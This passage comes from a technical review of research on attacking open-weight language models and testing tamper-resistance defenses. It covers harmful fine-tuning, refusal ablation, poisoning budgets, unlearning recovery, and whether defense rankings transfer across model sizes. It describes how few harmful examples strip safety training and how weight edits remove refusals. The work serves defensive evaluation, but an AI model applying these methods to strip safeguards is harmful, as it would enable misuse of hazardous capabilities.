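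Those shares amount to 25, 50, 75 and 100 harmful examples, and the absolute number probably describes the budget better. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that varied the amounts of clean and harmful data separately. The number of harmful examples mostly determined whether the attack worked. Someone who has the weights also has no filter to evade, so they can leave out the book passages.

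Training made five passes over the data. After each one, Bowen and colleagues used StrongREJECT to score the model's answers to 50 harmful requests from 0 to 1, then subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning. They fitted this "learned" score with a regression:

learned score = *α*ₛ + *γ*ₚ + *β* · log *N*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *γ*ₚ is a constant for each share of harmful data, and *α*ₛ is a constant for each model series, known as a fixed effect. The series constants account for anything that makes a whole series more or less vulnerable, such as one developer's stricter safety training, so the slope *β* reflects only differences between sizes within a series. The constants cannot account for differences that vary with size, as when a developer distills only the smaller models. The standard errors allow for the dependence between the several results from each model.

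After five passes, *β* was 0.063 (standard error 0.020, 95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.10, *p* = 0.001), so larger models learned more harmful behavior from the same data. An earlier version of the paper, which tested 23 models, reported 0.074. The slope was also positive for two other datasets. It was 0.040 for one that taught political bias (*p* = 0.022) and 0.024 for one that taught models to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year (*p* = 0.129).

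### The difference between 8 and 70 billion parameters

Converting the slope into a difference between two models requires the base of the logarithm, which Bowen and colleagues do not state. The size axis of their main chart has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each is about 2.72 times the one before, which points to natural logarithms. On that reading, the expected difference between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same series is

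0.063 × ln(70/8) = 0.063 × 2.17 ≈ 0.14

on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.22. If the logarithm were to base 10, the difference would be only 0.06. Even 0.14 is a modest effect for a nearly ninefold increase in size. The line also cannot continue indefinitely, because the score has a maximum.

The slope was 0.037 after the first pass over the data and stayed between 0.056 and 0.063 from the second pass on. If larger models only learned faster, the smaller ones should eventually have caught up and the slope should have shrunk. It did not shrink within five passes, but this was not a fair test because the learning rate fell steadily to zero, which left the small models little chance to catch up late in the run.

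The effect of size also depended little on the number of harmful examples. After one pass, the effect was weaker with smaller shares of harmful examples, but this pattern had disappeared by the later passes. Bowen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they did not test fewer than 25 harmful examples.

The paper offers two explanations for the trend. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn any behavior, or their safety training may be easier to remove. It suggests checking whether the trend is steeper for harmful behavior than for harmless behavior, which would favor the second explanation.

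### The opposite trend in Gemma 2

In Gemma 2, the larger models appeared to be less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results for all eight model series, and the lowest of eight noisy estimates is probably too low. A test that treated Gemma 2 as if they had chosen it in advance would exaggerate the reversal.

To correct for this, they assumed that the true slopes of the eight series come from one normal distribution with mean *μ*₀ and variance *σ*₀², which they estimated from the data. Each series' slope then moves toward the common mean, and the noisier it is, the further it moves. If the errors in different series are independent, the corrected slope for a series with raw estimate *b* and standard error *s* is

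*w* · *b* + (1 − *w*) · *μ*₀, where *w* = *σ*₀² / (*σ*₀² + *s*²)

For harmful questions, Gemma 2's corrected slope after five passes was −0.063, with a 96% probability that the true slope was negative. A second correction, which does not assume a common distribution, gave −0.122, with an interval from −0.207 to −0.035. Under both corrections the trend was probably reversed, but the second estimate is about twice as steep. The reversal was clearer for political bias (−0.141), while the slope for insecure code was close to zero.

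One possible cause is that Google distilled only the smaller models. Another is that the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, was unusually vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues point out that it was more vulnerable than other models of about its size.

Gemma 2 comes in only three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so a single odd model can have a large effect on the slope. In a straight-line fit through those three sizes, raising the smallest model's score by 0.16 is enough to cancel a slope of 0.063, and raising it by 0.31 turns +0.063 into −0.063. Three models are too few to tell whether the smallest model's score distorted the slope in this way or the 27-billion-parameter model really was unusually robust. In the first case, Gemma 2 provides no evidence that large models can be made more resistant. In the second, the 27-billion-parameter model's training would be worth copying.

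Excluding Gemma 2 also changes the overall result. The effect of size is then statistically significant on all three datasets after every pass, except on insecure code after the first pass, where it falls just short of significance.

### How a fixed attack and answer quality affect the slope

Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and type of LoRA for every model. The same settings can't suit a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter one equally well, so part of the slope may reflect how well they suited each size. If the learning rate was too low for the small models, they learned less than they could have, and the slope is too steep. If it was too high for the large models, it damaged their answers, and the slope is too shallow.

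Using LoRA could also make the slope too shallow, because at a fixed rank it trains a smaller fraction of the parameters in wider models. The number of parameters LoRA adds grows in proportion to a layer's width, while the layer's own parameter count grows with the square of the width. Bowen and colleagues argue instead that the fraction is about the same at each size. The net direction of these biases is unknown. Finding it would take a hyperparameter sweep at each size, which is why *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a public framework for attacking open-weight models, includes automatic tuning.

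A later experiment shows how much borrowed settings might matter. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested attacks that fine-tune a model for only a few steps, using settings from smaller models for their largest ones. After two steps of one attack, Qwen3-8B answered 100% of harmful requests at least once in ten tries, while Qwen3-32B answered 8%. After five steps, Qwen3-32B answered 78%. A test that stopped at two steps would have passed the larger model but failed the smaller one. It is not clear how much of the delay came from real resistance and how much from settings that suited the smaller model.

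The StrongREJECT score also complicates comparisons between model sizes, because it measures how specific and convincing the answers are, as well as whether the model complies. A small model that has lost its safeguard completely can still score lower than a large one because it writes worse answers. Hossain and colleagues found this when they split the scores of their attacked Qwen3 base models into parts. Under malicious attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter model 0.84, but they refused almost equally often, 12% and 10% of the time. If the smaller model had refused 10% of the time without writing better answers, it would have scored about 0.78, so roughly three quarters of the gap came from the quality of the answers.

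The same effect could explain much of the 2024 slope. Subtracting each model's starting score does not remove it, because a model that refuses everything starts near zero however capable it is. Counting answer quality makes sense for estimating harm, since a detailed answer is more useful to an attacker than a vague one, but refusal rates would be more informative for judging whether safeguards get weaker with size.

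### TamperBench at 32 and 70 billion parameters

Hossain and colleagues searched for strong settings on each model in the larger TamperBench runs, which avoids the problem of a fixed setting. The last column of the table shows the difference that a slope of 0.063 per unit of natural logarithm would predict.

| Models | Attack | Score at 8 billion | Score of larger model | Difference | Predicted |
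|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | Harmful LoRA fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.93 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion | Harmful LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.86 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion | Jailbreak-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

Two of the three differences have the expected sign, and all three are smaller than predicted. This is unsurprising, because these attacks use only harmful data and include a search for the best settings, so even the 8-billion-parameter models score close to the maximum. For Qwen3, the gap under the first attack also disappears if the attacker can use whichever of the two attacks scores higher on each model, which gives 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.88 for the larger.

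Each search was run only once, and the conditions may have differed between model sizes. The searches on the larger models used 30 trials and 64 harmful examples, while the main TamperBench experiments used 40 trials and 1,350 examples. Hossain and colleagues do not state which set-up produced the 8-billion-parameter scores. If they came from the main set-up, the larger models reached similar or higher scores after an attack with about a twentieth of the data. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the data from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70, so a mismatch could hide some of the larger models' extra vulnerability.

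### Base and post-trained models

Post-training also changes how vulnerable a model looks, but in opposite directions in different families. Hossain and colleagues attacked two versions of each Llama 3 and Qwen3 model, the pretrained version and the one the developer had post-trained. The table gives average harmfulness under malicious attacks, as scored by their second grader, the small fine-tuned one. The main grader's scores show the same overall pattern.

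| Model | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

After an attack, post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than their base versions at all three sizes, but post-trained Qwen3 models were less harmful than theirs at all four. In Llama 3, the difference came mostly from the post-trained models giving better answers rather than fewer refusals. At 8 billion parameters, both versions refused 10% of the time. In a sample of outputs, base models tended to continue the prompt instead of answering it, and still did so to some extent after the attack. In Qwen3, post-trained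 models wrote less specific and less convincing harmful answers, and at 4 billion parameters they also refused more often than base models (15% against 9%).

The choice between base and post-trained models also affects the size trend. From 1 to 8 billion parameters, harmfulness rises by 0.16 among the Llama 3 base models but by only 0.02 among the post-trained ones. A study of only the post-trained Llama models would therefore miss most of the increase seen in the base models. In Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, harmfulness rises by 0.07 among the base models and by 0.14 among the post-trained ones. The choice affects comparisons between families too. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models are practically tied, but Qwen3 looks more resistant after post-training.

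### Newer model series

Studies from 2026 test newer and much larger models, though with different attacks, and their findings on the effect of size conflict. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) compares 24 models under an attack that weakens refusal by editing weights without fine-tuning. On cybersecurity requests, refusals fell by 22.8 percentage points for Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) and not at all for Mistral-Large (123 billion). Across the 24 models, the safety-training method was the best predictor of vulnerability, and size did not predict it. Models trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, typically lost about 30 points, while those trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lost 5 to 8. Mixture-of-experts models were more resistant on average. Because each developer tends to use its own safety-training method, the differences between methods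 may reflect other differences between developers.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases from four developers under similar attacks. It found that whether the newer model was more resistant depended on the pair of releases, the attack method and the budget.

Two other studies examine a related effect, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between this effect and model size across 13 models. Models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation, and the smallest models hardly changed. If tampering with refusal had a similar threshold, experiments that end at 72 billion parameters would miss it. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports no clear relationship with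 size across eight models. One of the eight barely changed, possibly because LoRA has less effect on its unusual hybrid architecture, so an attack that suits most architectures can make an unusual one look safe.

### Attack budgets and the order of defenses

For models without an added defense, the amounts of harmful fine-tuning data that are enough to undo safety training in small models also seem to be enough at 14 to 72 billion parameters. The size trend in the 2024 study appeared with at most 100 harmful examples, and 64 were enough for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 72% to 79% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became similarly compliant.

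These studies fix the budget and measure the score, whereas a recovery cost fixes the score and measures the budget. Converting one into the other requires knowing how quickly the score rises with the budget. Suppose that the score depends on model size *N* and the number of harmful examples *B* as

score = *α* + *β* · ln *N* + *δ* · ln *B*

Holding the score constant makes the required budget proportional to *N* raised to the power −*β*/*δ*, so −*β*/*δ* is the exponent *b* in the earlier model of the recovery budget. In a hypothetical case where doubling the number of harmful examples adds 0.10 to the score, *δ* is 0.10/ln 2, or 0.144. With *β* at 0.063, the exponent is −0.44. An attack that needs 100 examples at 8 billion parameters would then need about 39 at 70 billion, but it would take 3.4 times as much computation because each example takes nearly nine times as much to process. Every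 problem with *β*, including the contribution of answer quality, also affects the estimate of *b*.

A figure like this helps a tester choose a starting budget. If an attack with 39 examples fails to break the undefended 70-billion-parameter model, the attack is probably badly tuned, and its failure against a defended version would not show that the defense works.

It does not help to predict the order of defenses. Let *C*₀(*N*) be the cost of tampering with an undefended model of size *N*, and let defense A multiply that cost by *M*_A(*N*) and defense B by *M*_B(*N*). Then

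*C*_A / *C*_B = (*M*_A · *C*₀) / (*M*_B · *C*₀) = *M*_A / *M*_B

The effort needed to attack the undefended model cancels when A and B are compared, so even knowing exactly how it changes with size doesn't determine which defense ranks higher. The multipliers can change a great deal while this baseline barely changes, as in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, where DETER's lead over document filtering grew from 3-fold to 20-fold. To learn how the multipliers for TAR or Booster change between 8 and 70 billion parameters, researchers would have to apply those defenses at both sizes and attack the resulting models.

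## Testing the same defenses on several sizes and families

The direct way to test whether a ranking transfers is to train the same defenses into several models and attack all of them. Three teams did this in 2026, with models of 1 to 16 billion parameters. These models are far smaller than the largest open models, but they are enough to check whether a ranking holds across families or modest differences in size.

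### Seven defenses on three 8-billion-parameter models

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The two Llama models differ only in post-training, and Qwen3-8B comes from another family, so the experiment compares families and post-training but not sizes. The defenses were TAR, Booster, CRL, CTRL, SDD, T-Vaccine and RSN-Tune. CTRL rewrites the training data, and SDD teaches a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. T-Vaccine disturbs selected layers during safety training, and RSN-Tune trains only the neurons most involved in safety.

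The defenses largely failed on all three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The team published the individual scores only as a chart, and near-ties would make a rank correlation uninformative anyway. If only noise separated seven defenses, Kendall's tau between two models would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a tau of 0.5 would be weak evidence of transfer. The overall result did hold across the models, but mainly because the attacks were strong enough to defeat nearly all the defenses.

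Some defenses also made the models much less capable. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 40% to about 8%, below the 10% that guessing would give on its ten-option questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data did similar damage, so the CTRL method itself did not cause the drop.

Published settings did not always work on these models. SDD had little effect at its original learning rate, so Hossain and colleagues used one 40 times higher. They trained CTRL for 5 passes over the data instead of 50, because 50 made the model forget too much. They saw no benefit from RSN-Tune, which was designed to protect against harmless fine-tuning, even when they used the original code. A low rank in such a comparison may therefore mean that a defense is weak, that its settings suit another model, or that it was built for a different threat.

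Two versions of the TAR defense would rank differently, even on the same base model. The version that Tamirisa and colleagues released had an average harmfulness score of 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, according to the second of TamperBench's two graders. It still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other released defended models scored at least 40%. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR themselves and tested it against five attacks from the original paper, it lowered harmfulness only from 0.760 to 0.717.

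The attack budget also affected which defense looked best on that model. In the abstract of an earlier version of the benchmark, Hossain and colleagues wrote that CRL, then listed as Triplet, was often the most robust defense. That version used 64 harmful examples for one attack and 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, for jailbreak-tuning. CRL's average harmfulness was 0.25 lower than the undefended model's. With 1,350 examples, all harmful, CRL's advantage is only 0.06 on the second grader, and the released TAR model does far better. The team made other changes between versions, such as using more questions to measure utility, so the larger budget may not explain the whole shift.

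### Tuning a defense for each model

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether retuning the defenses would help, using Booster and a simplified version of TAR that simulates one attack step per update instead of the original's 64. For each defense, they tried 30 combinations of settings to find the one that left the model least harmful after an attack. The attack was weakened, and its settings were chosen to work well on the undefended model.

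Tuned Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Both models have about 8 billion parameters and Booster was tuned with the same search on each, so the difference must come from something else about the models or from chance in the search. The difference is large enough to change a ranking, since another defense that scored 0.2 on both models would rank below Booster on Qwen3-8B and above it on Llama-3-8B.

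The attack settings came from the undefended model and were not adapted to Booster, so the score of 0.07 under this weakened attack does not show what a stronger one would achieve. The search also selected only for lower harmfulness and did not reward keeping the model useful.

### SEAM and TAR at three sizes and in three families

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied the SEAM and TAR defenses to Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and to Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 2 billion. They then attacked the models without fine-tuning them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered under the attack that worked best on it.

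| Model | No defense | SEAM | TAR | SEAM minus TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 80 | 61 | 16 | 45 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 89 | 80 | 22 | 58 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 86 | 73 | 28 | 45 |
| Qwen, 1 to 2 billion | 70 | 63 | 30 | 33 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 96 | 80 | 76 | 4 |

The order was the same on all five models, with TAR the most resistant and the undefended model the least. This is modest evidence because only two defenses were compared. If a coin toss decided which defense led on each model, the same defense would lead on all five one time in 16.

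The gaps between defenses changed much more than their order, and differed more between families than between sizes. TAR's lead over SEAM was 45 to 58 points among the Llama models and 4 points on Gemma. TAR would pass on the other four models and fail on Gemma under a standard that allowed at most 50% attack success. The order reversed under some individual attacks. On the largest Llama model, one attack succeeded 6% of the time against SEAM and 9% against TAR, and on Qwen another succeeded 16% of the time against SEAM and 26% against TAR.

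SEAM's scores seem to vary between training runs. Its highest score on the 1-billion-parameter Llama is 61% in the comparison of sizes and 75% in the comparison of families, while the scores for TAR and for no defense are the same in both.

These scores come from a full search, which tried 48 settings on the smallest Llama model and 96 on the largest. Kuo and colleagues also used three sets of harmful requests to estimate how well one of the attacks would do with fewer settings, chosen at random. The number of settings tried affects the ranking.

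| Requests | Llama model | SEAM, 5 settings | TAR, 5 settings | SEAM, full search | TAR, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1 billion | 12 | 4 | 43 | 10 |
| BeaverTails | 8 billion | 16 | 12 | 73 | 26 |
| AdvBench | 1 billion | 13 | 1 | 72 | 9 |
| AdvBench | 8 billion | 16 | 35 | 96 | 68 |
| HarmBench | 1 billion | 14 | 5 | 59 | 16 |
| HarmBench | 8 billion | 22 | 52 | 93 | 77 |

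TAR leads in every row with the full search. With five settings, TAR leads on all three sets at 1 billion parameters, but SEAM leads on AdvBench and HarmBench at 8 billion. Whether the ranking holds across these sizes therefore depends on the attack budget. The full search is a better guide to the worst case, because an attacker who has the weights can keep searching. The smaller budget is a better guide to what someone would get from a few quick tries.

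The AdvBench reversal is more reliable than the HarmBench one. The TAR model with 8 billion parameters answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack, compared with 1% for SEAM. In their main results, Kuo and colleagues also report that TAR model's HarmBench score under the full search as 33%, not 77%, and they don't explain the difference.

TAR reduced usefulness more than SEAM did, and the reduction was smaller in larger models. Kuo and colleagues scored from 0 to 100 how closely each model's answers to harmless requests matched reference answers, and measured how often the model wrongly refused.

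| | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with reference answers, no defense | 29.0 | 31.0 | 31.6 |
| Match with reference answers, SEAM | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Match with reference answers, TAR | 22.9 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| Harmless requests refused, no defense | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, SEAM | 2.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, TAR | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

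On the largest model, TAR refused harmless requests about as often as SEAM did, but this doesn't show that TAR does little harm to larger models' other abilities. At 8 billion parameters, the only size at which Kuo and colleagues ran the MMLU knowledge test, accuracy was 68.0% without a defense, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. TAR therefore removed 30% of the model's original accuracy. It is unclear whether that loss would grow or shrink on a larger model.

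### A ranking that held, and the attack behind it

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defense of their own, ART, which trains a model against one of the attacks they used. They added it to an undefended model, to SEAM and to TAR, on both Gemma with 1 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion. These are the success rates of the attack that ART trains against, in percent:

| | Gemma, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
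|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93 | 99 |
| SEAM | 80 | 98 |
| TAR | 76 | 83 |
| SEAM and ART | 64 | 78 |
| TAR and ART | 55 | 67 |
| ART alone | 49 | 65 |

All six variants rank in the same order on both models, so tau is 1. A random order would match one time in 720. This is the clearest case of a ranking that carried over between models of different size and family, even though the two tests used different graders and different amounts of ART training. However, the variants all combine the same three methods, so they are not independent defenses, and two of the gaps on Llama are only one or two points.

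The agreement also covers only one attack, which ART was designed to resist. Kuo and colleagues tested fine-tuning only on the Llama model, where ART alone made almost no difference. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, the model answered 76.8% of harmful requests with ART and 76.6% without it. A developer who chose ART based on the ranking in the table would not have made the model safer against fine-tuning, even though the ranking transferred.

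Other defenses changed places too. Four earlier ones have scores for both attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama:

| | Fine-tuning | Attack without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87 |

Four of the six pairs keep their order and two reverse, so tau is 0.33. Changing the attack on one model altered the ranking more than changing the model altered the ranking of the six ART variants. Booster scored 71.8% under fine-tuning, only about five points below the undefended model. This fits its weak result on Llama-3-8B in TamperBench better than its strong one on Qwen3-8B.

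### RepSelect and five other unlearning methods

Refusal is only one kind of safeguard, and methods that remove knowledge might carry over differently across models. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) compared six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 15.7 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active. Each method had to remove five things, one at a time: knowledge about biological weapons, knowledge about cyberattacks, facts about real people, abusive answers about animals, and flattery.

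Their own method, RepSelect, is based on an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to undo. When a training program computes how to change the weights so that a model forgets some text, the strongest directions of change mostly involve common words and broad subjects. Harmless text uses these too, so changing the weights along those directions damages the model generally. An attacker's fine-tuning also moves the weights along them. Of the attacker's weight change along the directions the researchers analyzed on Llama, about a third fell into the 50 strongest. RepSelect weakens the strongest directions before updating the weights, so that most of the change goes into details specific to the unwanted text. It put about 6% of its change into the 50 strongest directions, compared with 33% to 41% for four existing methods.

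The researchers ran a 30-trial search for each method on every combination of model and topic. They applied the same utility limit to all methods, capping how far the model's predictions for ordinary Wikipedia text could drift from the original. They then fine-tuned each model on related material for ten passes and recorded the highest probability it gave to the unwanted answers.

RepSelect came first in all 15 combinations. Its reduction in that probability was 4 to 40 times as large as the runner-up's, with a median of 10. For biology on Llama, the probability after fine-tuning was 16.8% without unlearning, 14.8% with the method NPO and 3.8% with RepSelect. The effect on abusive answers was much smaller, a reduction of about 13%. RepSelect therefore ranked first on both dense and mixture-of-experts models, and for both knowledge and behavior, but the size of its effect varied. The settings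 also had to change, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite needed update steps 30 to 100 times as large as the dense models did.

A method that wins everywhere reveals little about whether the rest of the ranking transfers. Most of the other methods hardly changed the model within the utility limit, and Sondej and colleagues give their scores after ordinary fine-tuning only in a chart. They do print scores for two other tests on Llama and Qwen. One places five sample answers in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. The other is a fine-tuning attack tailored to RepSelect, which proved weaker than ordinary fine-tuning. For biology, with lower scores meaning that less knowledge came back, the results were:

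| | Llama, prompts | Qwen, prompts | Llama, fine-tuning | Qwen, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.517 | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.068 |
| RepSelect | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| SimNPO | 0.148 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.068 |
| RMU | 0.294 | 0.073 | 0.161 | 0.068 |
| Gradient difference | 0.394 | 0.094 | 0.154 | 0.056 |
| UNDIAL | 0.510 | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.068 |
| NPO | 0.511 | 0.111 | 0.137 | 0.061 |

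Under prompts, 13 of the 15 pairs of methods have the same order on Llama and Qwen (a tau of 0.73). Under fine-tuning, three pairs tie on Qwen, and 10 of the other 12 have the same order on both models. The ranking transfers less well for abusive answers, where 10 of 15 pairs have the same order under prompts (a tau of 0.33) and 9 of 14 do under fine-tuning, with one pair tied.

RepSelect's wins account for much of this agreement. Among the other five methods, 24 of the 36 untied pairs across both topics and both tests keep their order between Llama and Qwen. That is 67%, compared with 50% by chance, and many of the differences are only a few thousandths. By comparison, small models in *DataDecide* ordered about 80% of the pairs of training datasets correctly.

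The search for good RMU settings had uneven results. On biology, 30 trials found no settings that made a difference against the tailored fine-tuning attack, with scores of 0.161 on Llama and 0.068 on Qwen, compared with 0.164 and 0.068 without unlearning. On abusive answers, RMU lowered Qwen's score from 0.142 to 0.048, better than RepSelect's 0.102, but lowered Llama's only from 0.165 to 0.141. The search limited RMU to the same three layers on every model, so a wider choice might have helped. A looser utility limit apparently would not have helped, since no competing method got below 0.11 for biology on Llama under ordinary fine-tuning, even when the limit was 30 times higher.

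### Leakage under prompts and recovery by fine-tuning

The table also shows that the ranking depends on which kind of recovery a study measures. On Llama, the five methods other than RepSelect rank in the opposite order under prompts and under fine-tuning. SimNPO leaks the least of the five under prompts but is no better than no unlearning under fine-tuning, while NPO does best of the five under fine-tuning but hardly protects against prompts. The researchers tuned each method separately for each kind of test, so the two columns describe different versions of the model. The fine-tuning scores are also within only 0.027 of one another. Even so, a ranking from one test can't be relied on to predict the ranking on the other.

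Most studies that test unlearning at several model sizes measure only what a model reveals when prompted. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four models of 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about some of the people in them. They then trained each model to stop answering questions about certain people, and tested it by asking those questions and by having it complete the biographies.

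With gradient ascent, larger models withheld the answers better but also kept more of the biographies. SimNPO gave a similar result. A test that only asks questions would therefore overstate how much a larger model has forgotten, and the error would grow with size. With a third method, which teaches the model to reply that it does not know, the smallest model could still complete the biographies almost perfectly. A ranking based on questions alone would have missed the effects of both size and method.

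The same experiments suggest that results may also change with scale because of differences in training data. Krishnan and colleagues repeated some biographies ten times as often as others in the training data. After unlearning these people's employers, the smallest model kept about 20 percentage points more of its ability to complete their biographies than it did for people who appeared less often. Common facts were also harder to remove from OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a dangerous fact may appear more often and be harder to unlearn, whatever the effect of the extra parameters. These experiments did not measure how much fine-tuning would bring the facts back.

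The wording of the test can even affect which method leaks less. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, used two methods, WHP and GA+KL, to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and of US senators from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. WHP retrains a model to give generic continuations, while GA+KL directly lowers the probability of the facts and holds other outputs steady. They scored each question by how densely the people and things it named were connected to the rest of the subject.

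Before unlearning, models recalled densely connected facts more often. This correlation was weaker but still positive after WHP. It turned negative after GA+KL for both topics and all four models. The pattern held across sizes, but the four models come from three series, so size and family changed together.

Shah and colleagues then reworded the questions, without changing the questions' meaning, to name more or fewer connected things. The figures are the share of answers that were factually correct, averaged over models and topics.

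| | WHP | GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsely connected questions, original | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| The same questions, rewritten to be denser | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Densely connected questions, original | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| The same questions, rewritten to be sparser | 0.12 | 0.62 |

GA+KL looks far safer on questions rewritten to be dense, and WHP looks far safer on questions rewritten to be sparse. The original questions fit this pattern less well, because GA+KL leaked more on the dense ones than on the sparse ones. Still, two teams testing these methods on the same model could publish opposite rankings if they worded their questions differently. If the teams had also used different models, they might well have attributed the disagreement to the models.

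### When every defense has its own base model

Such misattribution is hard to avoid when a study tests each defense on a different model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, for example, tests Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model with safety built into its pretraining, and a Llama with a self-destructive defense. Attacks through prompts and internal activations substantially raised the rate of harmful answers, which supports the study's main argument that developers should test safeguards against such attacks as well as fine-tuning. But the results cannot be used to rank the safeguards, because the three models also differ in size and family.

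The problem is easy to write down. Let *u*(*m*) be the score of model *m* under attack without a defense, and let *e*(*d*, *m*) be the change that defense *d* makes on that model. A test of the defended model measures only the sum

score = *u*(*m*) + *e*(*d*, *m*)

If defense A is tested on one model and defense B on another, the difference between their scores reflects both the defenses and the models, and repeating the tests won't separate the two effects.

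In Kuo and colleagues' results, TAR was more resistant than SEAM on both Qwen and Gemma. But if one team had tested SEAM only on Qwen and another had tested TAR only on Gemma, the scores would have been 63% and 76%, and SEAM would have looked better by 13 points. Across the three families there are six such mismatched comparisons, and SEAM comes out ahead in two of them.

Testing the undefended models as well helps a great deal, because it lets us compare how much each defense lowers the score. SEAM lowered Qwen's score by 7 points and TAR lowered Gemma's by 20, so comparing the reductions gives the right order, as it does in all six mismatched comparisons. But this works only if a defense has a similar effect on every model, or if one defense is better by a wide margin. Booster doesn't reliably meet either condition on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, since its effect on one is a poor guide to its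 effect on the other.

An undefended counterpart is also not always available. For the Llama with the self-destructive defense, the counterpart is the model Meta released. But for the model with safety built into its pretraining, someone would have to pretrain a second model.

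## Tests of very large open-weight models

The three experiments that put the same defenses into several models used models with at most 16 billion parameters. Researchers have attacked much larger models, but mostly to learn how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, rather than how much effort it takes to remove them. A larger model can be more dangerous after tampering without being easier to tamper with.

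### The safety gap up to 405 billion parameters

Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research group FAR.AI, built *The Safety Gap Toolkit* to compare what a model can do for an attacker before and after its safeguards are removed. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

*D* = *A* × *c*

*A* is the model's accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and *c* is its compliance rate, the share of openly harmful requests it answers. The safety gap is *D* after an attack minus *D* before it. To measure compliance, the team assembled 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, because WMDP's own questions are mostly harmless and models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also scores each WMDP question by which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so a refusal does not count as a wrong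 answer.

The study covers five Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. The attacks were fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, fine-tuning on 50 or 1,000 harmless ones, and refusal ablation, which edits the weights without training. None of the models had a tamper-resistance defense.

Before an attack, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biology requests. Afterwards they complied with up to 95%, and *D* rose with model size. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP was about 55% for the smallest Llama and 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it.

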